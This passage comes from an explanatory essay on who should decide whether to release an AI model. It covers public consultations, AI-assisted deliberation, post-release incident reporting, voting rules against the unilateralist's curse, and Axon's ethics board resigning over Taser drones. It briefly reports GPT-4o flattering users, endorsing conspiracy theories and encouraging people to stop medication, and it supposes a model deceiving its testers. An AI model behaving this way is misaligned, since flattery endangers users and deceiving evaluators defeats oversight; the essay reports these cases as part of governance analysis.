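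OpenAI acknowledged the limits. It had chosen the prompts, the participants had to read English, and the 80% figure depended on how an AI model read a document that leaves much open to interpretation. It also never asked the participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of feedback.

Meta has held the longest series of public consultations. Besides a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, it lists the following.

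| Forum | Participants | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | 257 in five countries | How Meta should approach climate misinformation |
| Generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should guide how AI engages with users |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 887 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | How AI agents should personalise their help and interact with users |
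| AI agents, 2025 | 503 in India and the US | How people should use AI agents, and where they see most value |

According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, a recurring theme of the forums on chatbots and agents was that people accept many uses of AI as long as companies inform them properly. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* explains that Meta and Stanford brought in five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, for the latest forum. Meta's overview of the series names only one resulting product change, an automatic muting tool for its virtual worlds, which came from the forum on bullying. Meta adds that public input can take time to influence its decisions.

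The companies used none of these programmes to decide whether to release a model. They asked participants how a model should behave, and anyone who thought it should not be released had no way to influence that decision. Nearly all of the consultations were at Level 1, and the companies chose the questions.

### The review of 80 projects

The same pattern appears outside the largest companies. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites Delgado and colleagues' review of 80 participatory AI projects to argue that most participation stops at consultation. The reviewers searched computer science publications for papers on AI systems designed with the help of the people they affected, in fields such as healthcare, education and content moderation, and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved.

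| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Comment on the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero is the most relevant figure for a release decision, but it partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. If a community rejects AI at the first meeting, the project does not lead to a paper about designing an AI system. The other figures are harder to discount. In 74 of the projects, the leaders picked the participants, sometimes from whoever was easy to reach. One interviewee told Delgado and colleagues, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing.

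The review dates from 2023, and most of the projects were much smaller than a frontier model. However, sharing power should be easier in small projects, since they have fewer users to consult and less money at stake.

### AI that drafts a group's position or argues it

A panel of 100 people can't represent every kind of user, and a discussion among a million would be unmanageable. Some researchers hope AI can make larger discussions workable. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published an experiment in *Science* that tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each member wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member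 would rank the drafts, and the system presented the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticised it, and the system wrote a new version.

In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage was modest, and the mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The machine also works only on what people write, so each person still has to read, think and respond.

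Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that burden in *HABERMOLT* by letting AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. On their public platform, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions while the user is away, state an opinion, propose a group statement and rank the other agents' proposals. The platform picks a winner from the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of proposals. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the platform then recalculates the result.

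By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. The agents sounded too much alike. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words. Opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic were more varied, though there were only 33 of these. Users who noticed that an agent misrepresented them could correct it, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform ever revised an opinion.

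The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them, where 2 meant a direction without specifics. Statements from a single language model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but both judges rated them less representative of the participants. Everyone may endorse a statement because it only calls for adequate safeguards, but a release body would have trouble using it.

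Enríquez and colleagues want AI to summarise, translate and moderate, and people to make the judgements. HABERMOLT's results support that division of labour. If thousands of agents built on similar models all favoured a release, their agreement might mostly reflect what those models tend to write. There would also be an obvious conflict of interest if one of those models came from the developer that wanted to launch.

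### Reports from users after release

Users learn many things about a model only by using it, so a panel that meets before launch cannot take them into account. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. About a week later, OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) attributes the posts' success partly to luck, because the examples were funny or shocking enough to spread on social media. A less striking fault that affects a few thousand people might never attract attention.

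One proposal is a formal system in which people report specific bad experiences with an AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action. The US system for reporting side effects of vaccines works this way. A single report of heart inflammation proves little, but an unusual number of reports after one vaccine prompts an investigation. For the COVID-19 vaccines, later analysis of such reports helped show that the higher risk was mainly in younger men.

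Combining the reports is essential. The US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, the overall patterns in those complaints have never led to enforcement or new laws. They also know of no mainstream AI equivalent to the vaccine reporting system.

Under the proposal, a release body would keep reviewing its decision after a model is released. It could, for example, approve a model on condition that the developer restores the previous version if weekly reports of dangerous medical advice reach four times their usual number. Evaluators would then investigate while the previous version was running. Dai and colleagues suggest a rollback as a possible response to dangerous behaviour in ChatGPT. They compare this power with the consent of the governed, which citizens can give in an election and later withdraw.

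A developer that administers the reporting system has the fullest information and can withdraw the model itself, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body knows less and has to rely on publicity or the law. If the developer had committed to it in advance, a surge in reports could instead trigger a binding public panel, which would raise the decision to withdraw a model to Level 4.

Counts of reports can be misleading, because a news story can cause a sudden increase and some groups complain less than others. The method also works much better for some dangers than others. Users can tell when a chatbot gives them alarming advice, but the victim of a cyberattack rarely knows which model the attacker used.

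### Ignorance, secrecy and delay

If evaluators settle whether a safeguard works, a public panel only has to decide how much risk to accept. This addresses the most common objection to such panels, which is that ordinary people don't understand AI. The harder problem is that the panel gets its facts from a briefing. People may react differently to "99% safe" and "a 1% chance of disaster", and few intuitively grasp the difference between one chance in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The organisers can present each figure in several ways, and if the answers change, the panel has not really settled on a limit.

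Secrecy is more difficult, because the developer wants to protect its trade secrets before a launch, and it would be unsafe to give 100 strangers instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. The panel's members could sign confidentiality agreements, but then they could not fully explain their verdict to the public they represent. They could instead set the limits months ahead by considering a fictional model with realistic abilities, which would not require any secrets. Those limits might not suit the real model, so a few members could later see the confidential results and check whether it differed in any important way.

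Panels also take time and money. According to the article on the OECD's site, the costs of travel, translation and paying participants in a project in Malawi exceeded typical AI development budgets. A frontier developer could afford such costs far more easily, so the delay would probably matter more to it than the expense. A panel that met once a year to set limits would not delay each launch, and a standing group chosen by lot could meet at short notice if a model raised a new question.

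### Who speaks for users, and who gains from asking them

Consultations often attract organised advocates, whose views may differ from those of the people they claim to represent. Choosing panel members by lot helps, but it can still leave people out. Anthropic asked only Americans, and OpenAI only people who could read English. Even a perfectly random panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and that group may be the one a model harms most. Advocates can fill this gap as non-voting witnesses who tell the panel about harms its members have never experienced.

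A representative panel can still treat a minority badly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiment amounted to a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. In a vote on a release, 70 people who would enjoy a new model could outvote 30 who would bear nearly all of its risk. A limit on the risk any group may face, whatever the vote, would protect the 30, but someone has to set that limit before the panel meets.

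The last objection is that companies use participation as publicity. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that a company can keep awkward subjects off the agenda and decide which recommendations are feasible. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) goes further, describing much of this participation as a facade that helps companies expand the use of AI. The consultations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each led to at least one change, so they do not prove bad faith. But the changes were small and none stopped a product, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if the public rejected something valuable.

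Supporters can reply that even advice has some force once it is public, as Liang and colleagues hoped for their review board. A company could make its intentions easier to check by announcing, before the panel meets, which level of control it is offering and on what grounds it would overrule the verdict. Cohen and Suzor want the public to be able to challenge decisions from outside rather than rely on the company's promise. This requires groups that can organise, institutions with separate powers, and information that does not come from the developer. If the company ignored the panel's verdict, the panel could then take its case elsewhere.

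## Which decision rule makes the fewest mistakes

Any decision rule will sometimes lead developers, evaluators and users to release a harmful model or hold back a useful one, even if it divides power fairly among them. How often each mistake happens depends mainly on how many parties must approve a release and whether they tend to be wrong at the same time.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, which then had almost no wild ones. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate the curse, in which the most optimistic of several parties decides for everyone, even if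 all mean well.

Their model applies to releasing an AI system. Let *V* be the total good the release does minus the total harm. Nobody knows *V*, so each of *N* parties estimates it, with a random error independent of the others' errors, and releases the system if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and *V* is −1, so the net harm is about as large as a typical error. A party then wrongly judges the release beneficial if its error exceeds +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that all *N* parties hold back is 0.841ᴺ, so the chance that at least one releases the system is 1 − 0.841ᴺ. That is 16% for one party, 29% for two, 50% for four and 82% for ten.

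The harmful release happens even though none of these parties is selfish and each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. This is because only the highest estimate matters, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, since the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. With five unbiased parties, the chance of a wrongful release is 58%, but it would rise to 84% if each party overestimated *V* by half a standard deviation because it stood to profit.

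The curse applies only when several parties can each release the same weights or comparable models. Five organisations with copies of the same unpublished weights are in this position, since any of them could post the file online. So are rival developers with similar models, and Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that this is common. A single developer with a closed model can still make the wrong decision, but the curse does not apply because nobody else can release that model.

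National laws may not solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country decides for itself, the country with the most favourable view is the most likely to go ahead.

### Five parties and two kinds of mistake

The table shows how five parties with these independent errors would do under different rules. The harmful model has a value of −1 and the beneficial one +1.

| Release needs the approval of | Wrongful release of the harmful model | Wrongful hold of the beneficial model |
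|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 0.01% |
| One named party | 16% | 16% |
| Three of the five | 3% | 3% |
| Four of the five | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority wrongly releases the harmful model only if at least three of the five parties mistakenly vote to release it. Exactly three do so 2.8% of the time, exactly four 0.3% and all five 0.01%, which adds up to about 3%.

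Requiring unanimity produces the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic party decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about the common good.

Majority voting makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than deferring to one named party. That party would match the majority only if its errors were about half as large as everyone else's. An evaluator with much better access to the model might meet that condition.

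The results also depend on how harmful the model is. If *V* is −2, the chance that at least one of the five releases it falls to 11%, because the parties can recognise a larger harm more easily. Larger harms may not be easier to recognise in AI, since a model that deceives its testers could be extremely dangerous and still look much like a safe one.

### Sharing evidence, demanding more of it, and deferring

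Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways for well-meaning parties to avoid the unilateralist's curse. One is to share their evidence and arguments before anyone acts. If the five parties exchange honest estimates and follow the average, they make each kind of mistake 1.3% of the time. A majority vote does worse because it ignores how far each estimate is from zero. But a developer may not know who else has a comparable model, and some evidence, such as working instructions for a jailbreak, is dangerous to share. People may also still disagree after hearing everything, as the Forecasting Research Institute's participants did about extinction.

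Parties that cannot talk to each other can each require a higher estimate of the model's value before releasing it. A party's decision to release changes the outcome only if nobody else releases the model. If everyone else has considered it and held back, the party's own favourable estimate is probably too high. In one of the paper's examples, an initiative's possible values and the parties' errors in estimating them follow the same bell curve, and the best threshold is 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. With four parties, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance of releasing the harmful model from 50% to 9%, but raises the chance that all four hold back the beneficial one from 0.06% to 6%.

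A party can also keep its own opinion but let somebody else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the extra risk of having several deciders. They consider it more promising to follow existing laws and customs, or to hold a majority vote among the parties able to act. A majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate, so one extreme opinion cannot determine the result. If the parties cannot hold a vote, each can imagine one and release only if it expects a majority to agree.

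Scientists have sometimes deferred to a group in this way. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the work. AI developers could likewise hold back comparable models until they had agreed on safeguards, although they would probably lose much more by pausing.

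### When everyone relies on the same evidence

So far we have assumed that the parties make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all members of a release body rely on one test report, which has a 20% chance of being misleading, and that each member independently has a 10% chance of misreading it. A single member is then wrong 26% of the time, a majority of three 22% and a majority of nine 20%. Adding more members cannot bring the majority's error below 20%, because extra readers can correct misreadings but not a misleading report.

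Adding test reports would reduce mistakes more than adding members. If three test teams each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a body that reads their reports correctly and follows the majority is wrong about 10% of the time.

In practice, errors are likely to be partly shared. The next table covers the five parties again, with half the variance in each party's error assumed to come from a common source, such as the same benchmark.

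| Release needs the approval of | Wrongful release with independent errors | Wrongful release with half-shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 41% |
| One named party | 16% | 16% |
| Three of the five | 3% | 11% |
| All five | 0.01% | 1.5% |

When the parties tend to make the same errors, letting any one of them release the model is somewhat less dangerous, but voting loses much of its advantage. If all five made exactly the same errors, every rule would be wrong 16% of the time. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that majority voting can tolerate some correlation between votes. For AI models the correlation may be high, since developers use similar tests and outside evaluators sometimes rely partly on the developer's own numbers, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

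### Voting against one's own evidence

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals if jurors think about when their votes matter. In that case, contrary to what many people expect, unanimity may not make a jury less likely to convict an innocent defendant, and a larger jury may be more likely to do so.

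The same reasoning applies to a body that needs all nine votes to release a model. Suppose each member has run a private test that is right 70% of the time, safe and unsafe models are equally common, and the members consider releasing an unsafe model and blocking a safe one equally bad. One member's test suggests the model is unsafe, but her vote matters only if the other eight approve. If they vote according to their tests, that means eight favourable results against her one unfavourable result. The odds that the model is safe are then (7/3)⁷, or about 377 to 1, so she should approve despite her evidence.

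If every member reasoned this way, however, all nine would approve every model, and nobody could infer their test results from their votes. The voting model therefore predicts that members with an unfavourable result will approve 77% of the time in this case. At that rate, each member approves 93.0% of safe models and 83.6% of unsafe ones. Eight other approvals multiply the odds of safety by (0.930/0.836)⁸, or about 7/3. This exactly offsets a member's own unfavourable result, so she has no reason to prefer either vote.

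| Rule for nine members | Wrongful release | Wrongful hold |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, if members follow their own tests | 0.002% | 96% |
| Unanimity, if members vote strategically | 20% | 48% |
| Majority, if members follow their own tests | 10% | 10% |

When members vote strategically, a body that requires unanimity to release a model releases more unsafe models and blocks more safe ones than a body that uses majority rule. Adding members would not help, since a unanimous body of strategic voters releases 14% of unsafe models with three members and 20% with nine.

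If the members are more cautious, unanimity does protect against wrongful release. Suppose they want to be 90% sure that a model is safe before releasing it, which makes sense if a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful hold. Under unanimity, strategic members would then release only 0.5% of unsafe models but hold back 85% of safe ones. Requiring six votes out of nine would release 2.5% of unsafe models and hold back 27% of safe ones. With the errors weighted nine to one, the six-vote rule does a little over half as much harm as unanimity.

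### How people vote in experiments

People vote against their own evidence in laboratory experiments. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people a decision similar to a jury's. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The groups' overall decisions matched the theory less closely than the individual votes did. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that later experiments with larger juries also found strategic voting, though generally less than the theory predicts.

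Members of a real release body would not know exactly how accurate their tests were, but they may still vote strategically. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) found that people could do so even when the experimenters did not tell them how accurate their information was.

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members wanted the same outcome and in groups whose members had conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different results. Letting people talk before they voted greatly reduced these differences and improved the results under every rule.

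*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials to the theory. In a real trial, one juror who refuses to convict usually causes a mistrial, after which prosecutors may try the defendant again. A release body could similarly answer a lone objection with more tests and a second vote. The objector would then have less reason to hide her doubts, because her vote alone would not permanently block the release.

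But discussion helps only if people share what they know. Unanimity encouraged this less than other rules did in an earlier model, which Mathis (2011) extends to cases where people can provide verifiable evidence. An evaluator can demonstrate an attack, but it is hard to prove that a developer has left out a bad test result. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

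In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues are more favourable to strict rules. In their model, a committee keeps gathering information until enough members vote for one of two options. Rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while simple majority is more vulnerable to impatient members. On a body of nine, the developer's three staff and two users' representatives could end the testing by simple majority if they were in a hurry. Under a two-thirds rule, they would need to persuade one more member.

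Discussing the evidence before voting therefore seems worthwhile under any rule. It is less clear how well discussion would work in a real release decision, where a developer has a much stronger reason to withhold information than a participant in a laboratory game does.

### Useful mavericks

The most common objection to the argument about the unilateralist's curse is that people who act alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress has come from people who defied the opinion of their time. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the hopelessness of the US military's position in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against publishing.

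*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis to the list. It argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already discourage people from acting alone, and that a general principle against doing so would slow progress in most fields.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. The curse may also have done some good in the past by counteracting excessive respect for authority. If that respect has weakened, as they think it may have in science, the curse is now more dangerous. Frontier AI developers compete to launch first, so they are unlikely to be too reluctant to release. Some of the famous examples also don't fit the model, which assumes that people want the same thing and disagree only because of random errors in estimating the common good. Slaveholders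 opposed Tubman because their goals differed from hers.

Stuart Armstrong makes a more practical objection in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He accepts the theory but argues that institutions already manage the problem in many areas. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for development even if it might have side effects, because later testing is meant to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, in weakly regulated areas and with new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three. A limited release on a developer's own servers allows for something like the later stages of drug testing, but publishing open weights does not.

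### Parties that already correct for the curse

Another objection is that the curse affects only naive parties. A rational party would realise that its choice matters only if everyone else holds back, and would take their caution as evidence against releasing. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this correction themselves but doubt that real people can usually work it out.

The correction also has a limit. If all parties were too cautious ever to release anything, none could infer anything about the others' evidence from their inaction, and each could trust its own judgement again. Rational parties with favourable evidence therefore settle on releasing only some of the time.

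Suppose 15 parties each judge a release correctly 75% of the time, good and bad releases are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. A party with favourable evidence should then release about 15% of the time. If every party does this, at least one releases a harmful model 43% of the time, compared with 99% if each follows its own evidence. They also all hold back a beneficial model 18% of the time. A majority vote would make each kind of mistake only about 2% of the time.

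Rational caution helps a great deal, but voting helps much more. Rational caution also requires each party to know roughly how many others could release the system and to trust them to be equally careful. Developers that keep their plans secret from one another may have neither that knowledge nor that trust.

### Strong groups and the choice of voters

Telling people to act with their group can make an already powerful group stronger. The 2013 version of the paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses. If each boss leaves whenever he thinks it best, the cartel may collapse, which would benefit everyone else. Similarly, a norm of following joint decisions could help the leading AI developers shut out competitors, which Aidan Gomez has accused them of doing in the name of safety. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people who are unable to act could also vote. For instance, many outsiders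 might have voted for Ellsberg to publish.

That reply raises the question of who should vote. Suppose two of the three developers who could release a model want to, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it would do more harm than good. The model would be released if only the developers voted, but not if everyone affected did.

A vote limited to parties able to release a model is also likely to favour release. A developer that considers a certain kind of model too dangerous may never build one, so it would have no vote and more optimistic developers would decide. Letting evaluators and former developers vote would correct some of this bias.

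Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding a party that wants to vote but will not accept the result. Excluding such a developer seems fair to those who have agreed to be bound, and gives it a reason to agree too. But the developer could still release its model, so the vote would bind only the others.

Outsiders may not have the information they need to vote well. If the dispute is over publishing a dangerous discovery, nobody can explain the discovery to the public without publishing it. The 2013 paper suggests that the people who know the secret imagine how others would vote if they knew it too. That would be hard for a developer with money at stake. It might be better to show the secret evidence to a few representatives whom the developer did not choose.

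### Facts that would favour each rule

For five independent parties, the best rule depends on how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful hold. If harmful and beneficial models are equally common, a simple majority does the least expected harm when a wrongful release is up to about five times as bad. When it is between five and about 150 times as bad, requiring four of the five votes is best. Unanimity is best only above that range, and only if the parties don't vote strategically. If a wrongful hold were more than 150 times as bad as a wrongful release, it would be best to let any one party approve the release. A wrongful hold might be that harmful for a tool that lets hospitals repair a flaw attackers are already exploiting.

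How bad a wrongful release would be depends partly on whether the developer can reverse it. If wrongly publishing a model's weights would be 100 times as bad as wrongly withholding them, the body should require four votes out of five. If the model instead stayed on the developer's servers and could be withdrawn after a twentieth of that harm, a wrongful release would be only five times as bad as wrongly withholding the model, and a majority vote would do slightly better than requiring four votes. This assumes that the developer detects the harm in time, which it might not for a cyberattack.

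The choice between voting and deferring depends largely on how independent the parties' judgements are. If the parties have run different tests and make different mistakes, combining their votes improves accuracy a lot. If half the variance in their errors is shared, a single evaluator whose typical error is only 20% smaller than theirs can be as accurate as a majority vote of five. It is then reasonable to defer to her, or to a regulator that relies on her, on questions of fact. The same reasoning supports letting a developer decide alone only if its better knowledge outweighs its commercial bias.

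Consensus depends more on whether the parties can check each other's evidence and have time to discuss it. If they can, they may correct a mistake instead of just outvoting it. If the developer controls all the important evidence, agreement may mean only that the others don't know what is missing. These calculations can't determine how bad each mistake is, so affected users have a strong claim to help set the required majority.

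Having one authority decide for several developers is still an advantage when each company has a good decision rule. If five developers each had an independent panel of five that decided by majority, the chance that at least one panel released a harmful model would be 15%, compared with 3% for a single panel whose decision bound all five developers.

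## What happened when committees voted and someone else had the last word

A good decision rule prevents mistakes only if somebody acts on the result, and most committees that advise technology companies cannot force the company to do so. In one of the best-documented cases, the ethics board of a police equipment maker studied a product for more than a year and voted against it. Within three weeks of the vote, the company announced a more ambitious version.

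### Axon's ethics board and face recognition

Axon makes the Taser, an electric shock weapon, and is the largest US producer of police body cameras. It set up an AI Ethics Board to advise it on civil rights and civil liberties. The dozen members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, became its chair. In The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*, Friedman said the members had been a little skeptical when Axon approached them but came to feel the board was doing good work.

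Axon's AI ethics board published its first report in June 2019, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*, and in the same year Axon announced that it would not put face recognition on its body cameras. The board had concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use there. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media and promoted legislation on licence plate readers, as the members recalled in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The company had rejected their advice on other occasions, but they stayed because they had joined knowing that the board was only advisory.

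Axon followed the board, but the product it gave up was already becoming unpopular, so it is hard to say how much of this was the board's doing. Civil liberties groups were campaigning against police use of face recognition, and Sentinel Colorado notes that this pressure helped push both Axon and the large technology companies to pause sales.

### The vote on the Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it was planning ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. The former members described what followed in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), written with the Policing Project at New York University's law school. It reports that some members considered uses such as crowd control and border patrol unacceptable from the start, so the board examined only the most persuasive use. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers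 facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A flying Taser might let them stay at a safe distance without killing anyone.

The board first designed the safest pilot programme it could think of, then voted on whether Axon should run it, assuming the company adopted every safeguard. This was sensible because members could not reject the pilot merely by imagining a carelessly designed version of the product.

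The safeguards were strict. A supervisor would have to confirm that each use complied with the rules before the officer could fire. Officers would have to be at the scene, and the drone would record video throughout. Axon would be able to disable the weapon if a customer misused it. All but one member also wanted the local legislature to authorise the drones before a police force could use them, which would have given affected people a say through their elected representatives.

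The members also wanted to know whether giving police Tasers reduces violence. Axon paid for a research review, which found only three studies that addressed cause and effect.

| Study | Finding | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago police | Overall use of force rose by 10%, with no fall in the use of guns | Use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012 |
| Las Vegas police | Officers used Tasers in place of medium and higher levels of force | It was a training exercise, so the officers were in no danger |
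| UK police | Officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers | More aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first |

These studies gave reason to doubt that a less lethal weapon would simply replace guns, but the board could not use them to predict what a Taser on a drone would do.

In May 2022 the members each said how they felt, debated, and then voted eight to four against the pilot. Friedman called the meeting "easily our most fraught ever". If the vote had been binding, it would have blocked the pilot whether approval required a simple majority, unanimity or anything in between.

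The four members in the minority pointed out that police in the United States had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the past year. They thought a pilot in a few cities could show whether the drone would save some of those lives, and that the safeguards reduced the danger enough to justify trying it. Some of them considered the requirement of democratic authorisation especially important.

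The eight in the majority accepted that the drone might save lives and that Axon was willing to adopt the safeguards. They doubted that the safeguards would work in real police forces, because they thought written policies too often went unenforced. Courts often shield officers from lawsuits, and employers usually pay when an officer loses one. The board had designed the pilot with an ideal police force in mind, but the United States has about 18,000 forces of very uneven quality, and a successful pilot would lead to sales to many of them. Even if Axon vetted its customers carefully, it would not know which officers would operate the drone. One study of Florida found that nearly 1,100 officers working there in an average year had previously been fired.

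Another objection was that officers watching a screen might find it easier to hurt people. Some members worried that expensive weapons would draw money away from alternatives, such as sending someone other than police to a mental health crisis. The members also disagreed about competition. If Axon went first and behaved responsibly, it might set a high standard for the industry, but it might also open a market for less scrupulous rivals and later abandon its own safeguards to keep up.

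Both sides expected the drone to work reasonably well when used responsibly. They disagreed about who would end up using it and how much risk was worth taking to find out, so more testing of the drone would have settled little. The majority was judging the whole future market, while the minority was judging a pilot in a few cities. An AI developer's committee could easily split in the same way over a limited preview that everyone expects to lead to a full release.

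### The school announcement and the resignations

The board thought Axon might go ahead despite the vote, which was one reason it had specified the safeguards so firmly. The board began work on a public report. Then gunmen attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and a school in Uvalde, Texas, where 19 children and two teachers died.

On June 2, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Its plan combined the drones with live access to security cameras in schools and other buildings. The company expected a working prototype in 2023 and a finished system in 2024, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022).

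Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, compared the drones to sprinklers, which are installed in advance to limit fire damage before the fire brigade arrives. He argued that the only workable response at present to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that a remotely operated drone would be much safer than sending an armed officer into a chaotic building. A trained human operator would make every decision to fire. Smith told the Associated Press that he had been "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman.

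Axon's announcement disclosed that a majority of the board had advised against police use of such drones, and asked the board to reconsider the question in light of the shootings. But the board had never evaluated drones in schools. The pilot had been for officers at the scene who could normally see both the drone and the suspect. The new plan put the weapon inside schools, under the control of someone far away, and relied on the kind of constant surveillance that the board had warned Axon against for years.

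The members also thought the plan would not work. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which Taser probes can't penetrate, and they shut themselves in classrooms. Axon proposed getting the drones into closed classrooms through holes cut in the doors.

Axon told the board about the plan shortly before making it public, and the members pleaded with the company to wait. "I begged Rick not to go public," Friedman told The Markup in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. He said that the board's operating principles required the company to consult it first, and that the board never got to explain to Smith why it had voted against the pilot.

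On June 6, nine of the twelve members resigned, writing that they had lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner. One of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the pilot. She thought police might be able to use the drone responsibly in the narrow case, but found the school plan "fanciful". Her resignation suggests that the members were protesting because Axon had skipped the step where they gave advice, and not only because they had lost an argument, since they had put up with having their advice rejected before.

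Axon halted the project the same day. In Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), Smith admitted that the company's passion for stopping mass shootings had led it to move quickly, and described the school drone as "an idea, not a product". He said he had wanted to start a public conversation. According to Balsamo's *Company halts plans for Taser drone after 9 members of its ethics* (2022), he also thought it unfortunate that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

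Friedman replied that there was no emergency, because by Axon's own timetable nothing would be ready for a couple of years. He seems right. A sudden disaster can be a good reason to overrule a committee if waiting would lead to deaths, but a few more weeks of discussion would hardly have delayed a product planned for 2024. Smith could also have started a public conversation about drones in schools without announcing that formal development had begun.

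### What became of the drone and the face recognition ban

Axon remained interested in drones after the pause. In January 2023, when the former members published their report, Axon was demonstrating new drone technology at its conference in Las Vegas, and Smith was discussing the school idea with teachers and school boards. That July, the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. It also told shareholders that a drone could probably have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings.

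If that estimate is even roughly right, the drones might have saved several hundred people a year, and the board's advice could have caused a very harmful wrongful hold. But Axon did not share its analysis when The Markup asked for it, and a drone available to police during a shooting might not have arrived in time or worked. Because nobody ran the pilot, there is no data to show whether the eight or the four were right, which is the usual difficulty with a hold.

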